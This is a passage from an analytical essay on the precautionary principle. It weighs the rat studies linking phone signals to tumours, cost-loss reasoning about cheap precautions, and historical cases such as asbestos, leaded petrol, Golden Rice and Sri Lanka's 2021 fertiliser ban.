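| Ramazzini (up to about 0.1 W/kg) | 0 of 412 | 3 of 401 | 1 of 209 | 3 of 207 |
| Japan (4 W/kg only) | 1 of 70 | – | – | 1 of 68 |

If the CDMA signal had no effect, there would be a 1.4 percent chance of all six tumours occurring in the highest-dose group and none among the controls. A single tumour among the controls would have raised that chance to 5.9 percent, above the conventional 5 percent limit for statistical significance. *Are Exposures to Multiple Frequencies the Key to Future Radiofrequency Research?* reports that one of the NTP's reviewers similarly worried that the early results would not have been significant if the controls had had the usual number of tumours.

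The toxicologist Meike Mevissen and colleagues reply in *Methodologically solid and analytically rigorous* (2025) that a control group without tumours is normal, because only 0.8 percent of untreated males of this strain develop one. At that rate, about half of all groups of 90 would have no tumours and fewer than one in a thousand would have five or more, so a tumour-free control group does not explain the result by itself.

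The longer survival of the exposed males is harder to explain. *Controversy in Electromagnetic Safety* reports that only 28 percent of the control males lived to the end of the experiment, compared with 50 to 68 percent of males in exposed groups. Heart schwannomas appear late in life, so rats that die young have less time to develop them. The NTP corrected for this statistically, but no correction can establish which tumours the dead rats would have grown. If the difference in tumours is attributed to phone signals, the same reasoning would imply that the signals roughly double a male rat's chance of reaching the age of two. The control males had worse kidney disease, which more likely explains their early deaths.

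The doses were also very high, from 19 to 75 times the public limit, and the highest warmed the rats. That objection does not apply to the Ramazzini study, whose top dose was close to the limit. *Risks to Health and Well-Being From Radio-Frequency Radiation Emitted by Cell Phones* argues that the two experiments reinforce each other because both found the same rare tumour. But the Ramazzini result depends on three rats, and chance alone would put all three in the exposed group 3.7 percent of the time.

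### The WHO's animal review and the Japanese–Korean repeat

The WHO commissioned twelve reviews. Mevissen led the one on cancer in animals, *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (2025). It covered 52 studies, which the reviewers considered too different to pool. They rated the evidence for gliomas and heart schwannomas in male rats as high certainty.

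In its *Spotlight on “Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer”* (2025), Germany's radiation protection office (BfS) objected that the review treated an organ as affected even if only one study found a significant increase in tumours there. With enough studies, chance alone will produce such an increase in one of them. The review rated the certainty of the evidence on a rare liver tumour as moderate, although only one of five long-term experiments, and none of eleven other studies, found an increase.

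Mevissen's team answered that a null result in one strain does not cancel a positive result in another, because strains differ. Other harms also vary between animals. DDE, for example, thins the eggshells of falcons but hardly affects those of chickens. But if a null result never counts against a positive one, it is hard to see what evidence could lower the rating.

BfS scientists then pooled the results themselves. According to *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026) by ARPANSA, Australia's radiation protection agency, they found an odds ratio of 3.3 for gliomas (0.46 to 23.84) and 9.11 for heart schwannomas (1.51 to 54.84), and reduced the certainty from high to low because the intervals were so wide. This is only partly the refutation that ARPANSA sees in it, because the whole interval for heart schwannomas lies above 1. The critics'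 own analysis points to an increase in the odds of these tumors, which could be anywhere from about 50 percent to about fiftyfold.

Neither side is entirely detached. Karipidis, who led the reviews of human studies and criticised Mevissen's review, works for ARPANSA. Mevissen's partner is a phone safety consultant, and one of Mevissen's co-authors is an unpaid adviser to the Ramazzini Institute.

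Teams in Japan and Korea repeated part of the NTP's work with the same strain of rat and a CDMA signal, so strain cannot explain any difference from the NTP's results. They chose 4 W/kg because 6 W/kg had warmed the NTP's rats. The Japanese study, *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity* (Imaida, Kawabe and colleagues, 2026), found one heart schwannoma in the exposed group and one in the sham-exposed group, which lived in identical chambers with the signal off. It found one glioma among the exposed rats, none in the sham group and two among rats in ordinary cages. The Korean study, *The International Collaborative Animal Study of the carcinogenicity and genotoxicity* (2026), also found no significant change in tumours, and neither team found DNA damage.

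Ron Melnick, who helped design the NTP study, and two colleagues replied that using a single dose and smaller groups had "systematically biased the study toward null results", according to Microwave News' *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project* (2026). They are right that each half of the project had little statistical power. With one tumour in the sham group, a simple comparison would have been significant only if at least seven of the 70 exposed rats had tumours. That is 10 percent, a higher rate than the NTP found even at 6 W/kg. If the risk at 4 W/kg lay on a straight line between the NTP's results at 3 and 6 W/kg, the Japanese team would have expected about three tumours, with about a one-in-five chance of seeing one or none.

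The two countries planned to combine their data, which would give a stronger test, but Microwave News' *NTP Lite* (2026) notes that neither paper does so. It adds that at least four exposed Korean rats died early for unknown reasons. In Japan the exposed rats lived longer than the sham group, as in the NTP study, but this time they did not have more heart tumours. ARPANSA's *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026) acknowledges that even 70 rats per group may be too few to detect rare cancers reliably. The repeat studies make the NTP's finding less likely to be right but do not disprove it.

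### Weighing rats against people

Experimenters can control how much radiation a rat receives, so a rat study can establish a hazard with little risk of recall or selection bias. It is much weaker evidence about the risk to someone holding a phone, partly because the NTP exposed the rats' whole bodies, while a phone mostly exposes one side of the head. Human studies measure that risk directly, though with less control, so they limit how large a risk the rat tumours could imply for phone users, even if the NTP was right about the rats.

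Acoustic neuroma, a benign tumour on the nerve between the ear and the brain, grows from the same type of cell as the rats' heart tumours, and the nerve runs close to where people hold a phone. If phone signals at everyday strength made these cells form tumours, acoustic neuroma would probably be more common among phone users. Karipidis's review found no increase. Either the effect doesn't occur at those doses or it is too small for such studies to find. The comparison is weaker for gliomas because, as ARPANSA points out, rat gliomas lack some of the molecular features of human ones.

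The rat findings are more relevant to IARC, which grades hazards. In 2011 it placed radiofrequency fields in Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic, because it found limited evidence in humans, mainly from the Interphone and Hardell studies, and limited evidence in animals. In 2019, after the NTP reported, IARC's advisers recommended a new evaluation as a high priority. They did so again in 2024, for 2025 to 2029. Imaida's team still gave 2B as the current grade in January 2026.

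The dispute over the rats could change that grade in either direction. If IARC kept its rating of the human evidence and raised the animal evidence to "sufficient", phone signals would normally move to Group 2A. If it instead found the human evidence inadequate and left the animal evidence at "limited", they would normally drop to Group 3. Neither move would mean that the estimated risk to phone users had changed. *Near-field and far-field exposures to radiofrequency electromagnetic fields and cancer risks* (Ziegler, Lagorio and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for a review of the existing reviews of human studies.

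### The US health department's request

The US government has become more suspicious of phones even as the evidence has become more reassuring. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration removed web pages that said phones were not dangerous. KFF Health News' *HHS Studying Cellphone Effects On Health* (2026) quotes a spokesman for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) as saying that the pages contained "old conclusions" and that the department was studying the subject.

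On 17 September 2026 HHS asked the public and experts for evidence on electromagnetic fields and wireless radiation. According to J News Network's *Federal comment period on electromagnetic fields, wireless radiation exposure closes Oct. 21* (2026), the questions covered exposure below the current limits, children and pregnant women, the combined effect of several devices, and whether official tests match the way people use phones. HHS also invited people to describe symptoms they attribute to wireless devices. The bioengineer Kenneth Foster told Pappas that a health agency would normally review all the evidence systematically, and that this is very different from collecting opinions about what made people ill.

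The request set no new limits. Comments closed on 21 October, and on 2 November Targeted News Service carried a letter from the campaign group California for Safe Technology, urging HHS to update the limits and recognise an "EMR Syndrome". The Federal Communications Commission is responsible for the limits, which it adopted in 1996. In 2021 a federal appeals court found that the commission had not adequately explained why it was keeping them, particularly regarding children, long-term exposure and illnesses other than cancer, but the court did not find the limits unsafe. A reasoned answer to those questions would be useful whatever it concluded, and HHS could help provide one if it assesses the studies it receives by their quality.

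### Prudent avoidance

In a 1989 report for the US Congress, Granger Morgan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a mild form of precaution for power lines, which some studies had linked to childhood leukaemia. Under this approach, called "prudent avoidance", people reduce exposure only in ways that are cheap enough to be sensible given how weak the evidence is. A utility might route a new line away from a school, for example, but not move an existing line. Weak evidence of serious harm can justify the remedy because it costs so little.

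The cost-loss rule shows how cheap the remedy must be. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that Interphone's 1.40 is a true causal effect. With 6 gliomas per 100,000 people a year, a heavy user would then face an extra risk of 2.4 in 100,000 a year, or 24 in 100,000 over ten years. Multiplying by 5 percent gives 1.2 in 100,000. If avoiding a glioma is worth 3 million euros, a precaution that removed the whole risk would be worth

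0.000012 × 3,000,000 = 36 euros

A 20-euro headset passes this test, and so does switching to the loudspeaker, which costs nothing. Giving up the phone fails it by a wide margin. At a probability of 1 percent, the precaution would be worth only about 7 euros, so the headset would fail too. Keeping the phone away from the head also passes Hansson's tests.

In Britain, an expert group chaired by the biologist William Stewart gave similar advice in 2000. The Stewart report found that exposure below the guidelines probably did not harm the general population, but that nobody could yet rule harm out. It recommended replacing the British public exposure limits with ICNIRP's stricter ones, discouraging children from making non-essential calls, and publishing each phone's SAR. It also recommended keeping the strongest part of a mast's beam off school grounds unless the school and parents agreed.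 As with the monarch butterfly, precaution included funding research. The government and industry then paid for a programme that spent more than £13 million by 2012 and found no evidence of harm.

### Stricter limits for masts

Some countries went further and lowered the limits for masts. Switzerland limits the signal from a mast to between 4 and 6 volts per metre, depending on frequency, in homes, schools and hospitals. ICNIRP allows 61 volts per metre at 2 gigahertz. Power rises with the square of the field strength, so a limit of 6 volts per metre allows about one hundredth of the power. Italy also had a limit of 6 volts per metre, but raised it to 15 in 2024 to accommodate 5G.

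No experiment shows that 6 volts per metre is safer than 15 or 61. A defender of the 6-volt limit could answer that the number need only be low and affordable, as in prudent avoidance. The stronger objection is that masts are the wrong target, because a phone held against the ear usually exposes its owner's head to far more radiation than a mast down the road does. A phone also raises its power when reception is poor, so if a strict limit or a protest keeps masts away from a neighbourhood, the people there may absorb more radiation from their phones. Any harm from the signals would then increase, and so would the cost of the network.

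### Does cautious advice cause worry?

Advice costs much less than moving masts, but it may make the risk seem greater. In 2005 the psychologists Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz published experiments in which people read texts about mobile phones. Some versions added that the authorities were taking precautions, such as setting stricter limits or keeping masts away from sensitive places. People who read those versions rated the risk higher and did not trust the authorities more. In a Swiss follow-up, mentioning precautions again raised the perceived risk.

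The readers had some reason to respond as they did. Governments seldom protect people from things they consider harmless, so a precaution is some evidence that officials are worried. But the officials may be acting on a 1 percent probability of harm while readers infer a much higher one. Officials could reduce the misunderstanding by stating the probability, or at least by explaining that the step is worth taking only because it takes almost no money or effort. These experiments measured opinions shortly after reading, not whether anyone slept badly or stopped using a phone.

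Worry matters more for people who report headaches, tiredness or burning skin near phones and masts. Their symptoms are real, and a double-blind test can show whether the signal causes them. In 2006, James Rubin and colleagues at King's College London exposed 60 people who reported such sensitivity, and 60 who did not, to a phone signal or a sham. Among the sensitive participants, 60 percent thought the signal was on when it was on, and 63 percent thought it was on when it was off. Their headaches were no worse with the real signal. By 2010 Rubin's group had reviewed 46 blind or double-blind experiments with 1,175 people who reported sensitivity and found no reliable evidence that they could detect the fields or that the fields caused their symptoms.

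Such sessions usually last minutes or hours, so they can't exclude an illness that takes months to develop, but they can test the common report that symptoms begin soon after a device is switched on. The likelier explanation for these symptoms is a nocebo effect, in which expecting harm produces symptoms. Michael Witthöft and Rubin tested this in 2013 by showing 147 people either a television report on the dangers of Wi-Fi or an unrelated film, then telling them they would be exposed to a Wi-Fi signal. There was no signal, but more than half reported symptoms that they blamed on it. Among the more anxious participants, those who had watched the Wi-Fi report had worse symptoms.

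This affects the calculation for the headset. Suppose a government sends a warning to 10 million phone users, and one in a thousand develops headaches, a harm valued at 500 euros per sufferer. The total harm is then 5 million euros, or half a euro per recipient. That is small compared with the 36 euros a heavy user might gain, but most recipients are not heavy users and would gain much less. A short note in the phone's manual on how to reduce exposure would reach the people who want it and alarm fewer of the others.

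## Missed harms, false alarms and the price of each

A headset is cheap enough to need no historical justification, but when a precaution is expensive, both sides appeal to the past. Defenders list early warnings that governments ignored, and critics list health scares that proved unfounded. The best-known collection of ignored warnings is the 2013 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency, an EU body. It contains 20 case studies, and the first of the two volumes, published in 2001, contains 14.

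### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that jagged asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the 2001 volume, traces what followed. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked the story. The same year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, and by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

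In 1930 two British officials published the first health study of asbestos workers. A quarter of the 363 workers had asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos dust, as did 66 percent of those employed for 20 years or more. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. In 1955 Richard Doll found that long-serving asbestos workers had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma and traced all but two to earlier contact with asbestos. According to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to the 2001 volume, Britain did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998, and the EU followed a year later. Gee and Greenberg estimated the likely toll in the EU at 250,000 to 400,000 deaths over 35 years.

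Only part of that century was a failure of precaution. Before 1930 the inspectors had grounds for suspicion but no proof, and a precautionary rule would have supported better ventilation and a check on the patient's story. After 1930 Britain had proof of asbestosis but failed to enforce its own rules. The uncertainty about cancer lasted longer. Whenever a factory reduced its dust, its owners could blame the known deaths on the old conditions, and nobody could test that claim for another 20 years or more. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna".

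### Leaded petrol, 1922 to 2021

Herbert Needleman and David Gee tell the history of leaded petrol in *Lessons from health hazards*, part of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume. In the early 1920s General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped it from igniting too early in the engine. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect along busy streets. Two years later, five workers at a New Jersey plant died within days and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms.

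The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. The physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, called it an "apparent gift of God". A committee then spent seven months examining 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still cause disease and urged further research. The Public Health Service never did that research, which left the industry to study the subject itself.

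In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that the supposedly unexposed people in those studies had already absorbed lead, which made the exposed groups look normal. Patterson's team found that modern bodies contained about 600 times as much lead as those of pre-industrial people. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered reductions of lead in petrol in 1973, 51 years after Clark's warning. By then carmakers also wanted unleaded petrol because lead ruined catalytic converters. The average lead level in American children's blood fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991. In July 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) cites an estimate that the worldwide ban prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

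Leaded petrol is a better argument for precaution than asbestos. In 1925 nobody had good evidence about the risk to the public, the product was not yet everywhere, and blending petrol with alcohol was an alternative. Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist, had praised such blends in 1921, although he expected alcohol from farm waste to cost two dollars a gallon. Delaying sales for a few years of independent research would have been a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the car.

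### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The 2001 volume contains only missed harms. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. For the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched for false alarms themselves, building on Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction, and accepted a case only if regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist.

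| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms happened in the United States. In 1977 the government required warning labels on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. Regulators held back food irradiation for about twenty years. In 1971 the agriculture department encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to do much more damage than it did. In 1976 the government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. By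 mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that was more common among the vaccinated, and six of those patients had died. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

Their figures do not support so broad a conclusion. The 88 cases came from critics, many of them from a few polemical lists such as ACSH's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which includes DDT and nitrites. The result of four out of 88 shows that the critics chose their examples poorly, but it does not show how often regulators overreact.

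The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the undecided cases. Among the 28 real risks and four false alarms alone, one alarm in eight was false. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, the share would be 36 of 64, or 56 percent. Some of these cases look more settled than they did in 2013. Hansen and Tickner listed as undecided whether Bt maize harms monarch butterflies, a question that field research had largely answered by 2004.

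Their definition of a false alarm also covers only dangers that do not exist. A rule that spent a billion euros to prevent a single illness would not count, because the illness was real. Yet Sunstein and other critics complain as much about rules that cost more than they are worth as about imaginary risks.

The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better way of choosing cases. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* explains that he took 31 public controversies of 1948 to 1971 from a book published in 1977 and judged them with the benefit of another generation of evidence. He found 18 warnings true and 13 false. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval for the share of false alarms runs from about a quarter to three fifths. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised institutions were more often true than those from officials or campaigners, and the amount of publicity made no difference.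 Mazur's judgements are disputable too, since Hansen and Tickner took mercury in fish from his book as an alleged false alarm and classified it as a real risk. The sample also leaves out every warning that never became famous.

### What a list of ignored warnings leaves out

Suppose historians in two imaginary countries each publish a book about 20 true warnings that their governments ignored. The books look equally damning, but the complete records are very different:

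| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings, ignored | 20 | 20 |
| True warnings, heeded | 30 | 5 |
| False warnings, ignored | 40 | 900 |
| False warnings, heeded | 10 | 75 |
| All warnings | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that were true | 50% | 2.5% |

In Country A, officials who act on a typical warning have an even chance of preventing a real harm. In Country B the chance is 1 in 40, so by the C/L rule a precaution should cost less than 2.5 percent of the loss it would prevent. Both books contain only cases from the first row, and more such cases would not show readers which country theirs resembles. A critic's list of false alarms that officials heeded has the same defect.

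The other rows are hard to fill in. When officials heed a true warning, the harm does not happen, so there is usually nothing to see. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, is an exception. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up its approval in 1960 and 1961, and people know what the delay prevented only because other countries had sold the drug. Heeded false warnings can also stay hidden, because a ban on a harmless product keeps people from using it and finding out that it is harmless. Few people write books about ignored false warnings, although these are probably the most numerous.

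The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to the 2001 volume accept that regulators must weigh the harm of being too restrictive against the harm of being too permissive. Case histories can show that warnings deserve investigation and how companies and officials have avoided investigating them. Deciding how much to spend on a precaution also requires evidence of how much past precautions have cost.

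### The life-years lost to delaying Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ordinary white rice has none. The World Health Organization once estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children went blind each year from vitamin A deficiency, and that half of them died within a year. Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues reported the first version in 2000, and in 2005 researchers at Syngenta produced one with up to 23 times as much beta-carotene.

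In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million healthy life-years over the previous decade because of the delay. They used a model in which waiting has value when a decision is hard to undo, as in the earlier example of the aquifer. They calculated that waiting made sense for India only if its government believed that approving the rice would cost at least $199 million a year. They treated that sum as a measure of the political power of the rice's opponents.

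The estimated loss is 140,000 life-years a year. Alexander Stein and colleagues had put India's whole annual loss from vitamin A deficiency at 2.3 million, so Wesseler and Zilberman were assuming that the rice would remove only about 6 percent of it. That is modest. Their other assumptions are more open to challenge:

- *A usable crop was ready.* Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover answer that breeders were still struggling to make one. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that its leading version yielded less than comparable local rice in Philippine trials, and it switched to another version. If technical problems explain eight of the ten years, the loss due to opposition falls to 280,000 life-years.
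- *People would have eaten it.* A study described in ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) links Filipino consumers' acceptance to good communication and to how easily they expect to be able to buy the rice.
- *Other remedies would have left the gap open.* In the Philippines, vitamin A deficiency among young children fell from about 40 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008 without Golden Rice, as the government promoted supplements and fortified foods.

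Strict regulation can cause technical delays, because developers who must compile a costly safety dossier for each version will test fewer versions. The technical delays are therefore not a complete answer, though opponents sometimes treat them as one. Caution over Golden Rice probably led to the loss of some life-years, but well under 1.4 million, and nobody has a reliable figure within that range.

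### The Philippine courts

Philippine courts have gone furthest in applying precaution to GM crops. Under rules adopted in 2010 for environmental cases, judges must apply the precautionary principle when a causal link is scientifically uncertain, and must give the benefit of the doubt to people's right to a healthy environment.

In December 2015 the Supreme Court used these rules to stop field trials of a Bt eggplant. It found uncertainty together with the possibility of serious and irreversible harm. It also struck down the government's 2002 regulations on GM crops. The court set this judgment aside in July 2016 because the trials had already finished. By then the government had issued new regulations.

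Under those regulations, the Philippines approved Golden Rice as food in 2019 and in 2021 became the first country to approve it for commercial planting. A group led by MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, went to court. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for both Golden Rice and Bt eggplant, citing weak monitoring and conflicting scientific views about their safety. The government contested the decision.

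Regulators nevertheless approved a GM rice with extra iron and zinc for commercial planting in April 2026, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). ISAAA promotes GM crops and was a party to the eggplant case. It has since helped organise workshops for judges, and participants at the first, in 2025, called for a "calibrated, risk-based application" of the precautionary principle. MASIPAG objected to the new rice too, citing weak safeguards and a threat to farmers' livelihoods, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026). It is less clear whether farmers may grow Golden Rice again. ISAAA's *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (2026) is poor evidence that they may, because its title names high-zinc rice but its summary names Golden Rice.

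The Philippine rule does not address uncertainty about the harms of blocking a crop, so a judge who applies it literally has no reason to consider them. A child who lacks vitamin A also faces serious and irreversible harm, and a farmer without Bt eggplant may have to spray more. In a randomised study in Bangladesh, where farmers have grown the eggplant since 2014, farmers who received it harvested about 50% more per hectare and spent over a third less on pesticides.

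### Sri Lanka's ban on synthetic fertiliser and pesticides

In his 2019 election campaign, Gotabaya Rajapaksa promised to move Sri Lankan farming to organic methods over ten years. As president, he instead banned imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides in May 2021. The government gave health reasons, including a kidney disease common among farmers, but it was also running out of foreign currency to pay for imports. It lifted most of the ban in late November, after many farmers had planted their main rice crop.

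That crop came to about 1.9 million tonnes of unmilled rice, compared with 3.1 million a year earlier. The shortfall equalled about 33 kilograms of milled rice for each of the country's 22 million people, or almost a third of what they usually eat in a year. Sri Lanka, which had been nearly self-sufficient in rice, imported it and compensated farmers.

Compost could not replace the fertiliser in time. Suppose a hectare of rice needs 100 kilograms of nitrogen. Urea is 46 percent nitrogen, so 217 kilograms would be enough. It would take 6.7 tonnes of compost containing 1.5 percent nitrogen to supply the same amount, and the crop can use only part of that nitrogen in the first season. For 750,000 hectares, the country would have needed at least five million tonnes of compost within a few months.

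It is harder to tell how much of the loss came from the missing fertiliser and how much from the missing pesticides. An experimenter would compare four groups of fields: with both, with fertiliser only, with pesticides only, and with neither. The ban moved almost the whole country from the first group towards the last in one season. The two effects may also depend on each other, since weeds that survive without weedkiller compete with the rice for the remaining nitrogen. Some farmers had old stocks, and fuel was becoming scarce. The following harvest is even harder to interpret, because fertiliser was legal again but many farmers could not afford or find it. Lack of nitrogen was probably the main cause, since rice yields respond strongly to it, but the national figures are not enough to prove it.

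### Sri Lanka's earlier bans on the most toxic pesticides

Sri Lanka had already restricted pesticides for decades at very little cost. Its suicide rate reached 47 per 100,000 people in 1995, one of the highest in the world, and pesticides were involved in most of the deaths. Many people acted on impulse during a short crisis, so their survival depended heavily on the toxicity of the products within reach. The government banned two very toxic insecticides in 1984, removed the rest of the most hazardous class by 1995, and banned another insecticide, endosulfan, in 1998. It phased out three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011.

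By 2005 the suicide rate had halved. David Gunnell and colleagues counted about 19,800 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the ten years before. Better hospital care probably contributed, but Duleeka Knipe and colleagues found a similar pattern after the later bans. Between 2011 and 2015 the rate of suicide by pesticide fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while the rate by all other methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1, so few people seem to have switched methods. Knipe, Gunnell and Michael Eddleston estimated that the bans saved 93,000 lives over 20 years, for less than $50 of direct government spending per life. Assuming that the suicide rate would have stayed at its 1995 peak without the bans gives about the same total, but that is a generous assumption. Even if the bans saved only a tenth as many lives, they would still have been cheap, at less than $500 per life.

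The bans of 1995 and 1998 do not seem to have reduced farmers' harvests. Gamini Manuweera and colleagues examined rice and vegetable yields around the time of the bans. Yields varied from year to year but did not drop after the bans, and the cost of growing rice did not jump. National averages could hide losses for some growers or crops, but a loss on the scale of 2021 would have been obvious.

These bans were not precautionary in the strict sense, because everyone knew the products killed people. They are still evidence about the losses a restriction causes, because those losses depend on what farmers can do without the product, however well the harm has been proved.

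### Cheap and costly restrictions

| Restriction | Target | Substitutes | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic pesticides, Sri Lanka | A few products | Less toxic pesticides | Stages over 27 years |
| Lead in petrol, United States | One additive | Other ways to prevent knock | Two decades |
| Golden Rice, Philippines | One crop | Supplements and fortified food, for children they reach | Permit revoked after planting began |
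| All synthetic fertiliser and pesticides, Sri Lanka | Whole classes of product | Far too little compost | Within weeks |

A narrow ban helps mainly because it leaves substitutes on the market. In 2015 Sri Lanka banned only glyphosate, suspecting it of causing kidney disease among farmers. Tea growers complained that they had no comparably cheap way to weed steep slopes, and in 2018 the government allowed the weedkiller again for tea and rubber. Even a ban on one product can therefore be costly if nothing else does the same job, and the substitute also has to be safer. A regulator can sometimes ban only certain uses of a product. DDT, for example, remained legal against malaria after the United States banned it on farms.

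Phasing in a restriction gives people time to find substitutes and officials time to notice mistakes. But when the harm is real, people remain exposed in the meantime. American cars went on emitting lead for 22 years after the first order to reduce it. Slow phasing suits cases where no substitute exists yet, but it is hard to defend where one is already on sale.

It is easy to misjudge whether a restriction is reversible, because its effects can remain after it is repealed. Rajapaksa's government reversed the import ban after about seven months, but by then it was too late to fertilise the crop. A government could just as easily restore a revoked permit for Golden Rice, but a child who went blind in the meantime would stay blind. Regulators should therefore ask how much damage a restriction could do before they would notice and correct it.

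Wildavsky's advice to proceed by trial and error applies to restrictions as well as to products. In 2021 Sri Lanka's government could have withheld fertiliser in one of the country's 25 districts, pesticides in another and both in a third, and compensated the farmers there for their losses. After one harvest it would have known roughly how much the national ban would cost, and whether the lack of fertiliser or of pesticides would do more damage.
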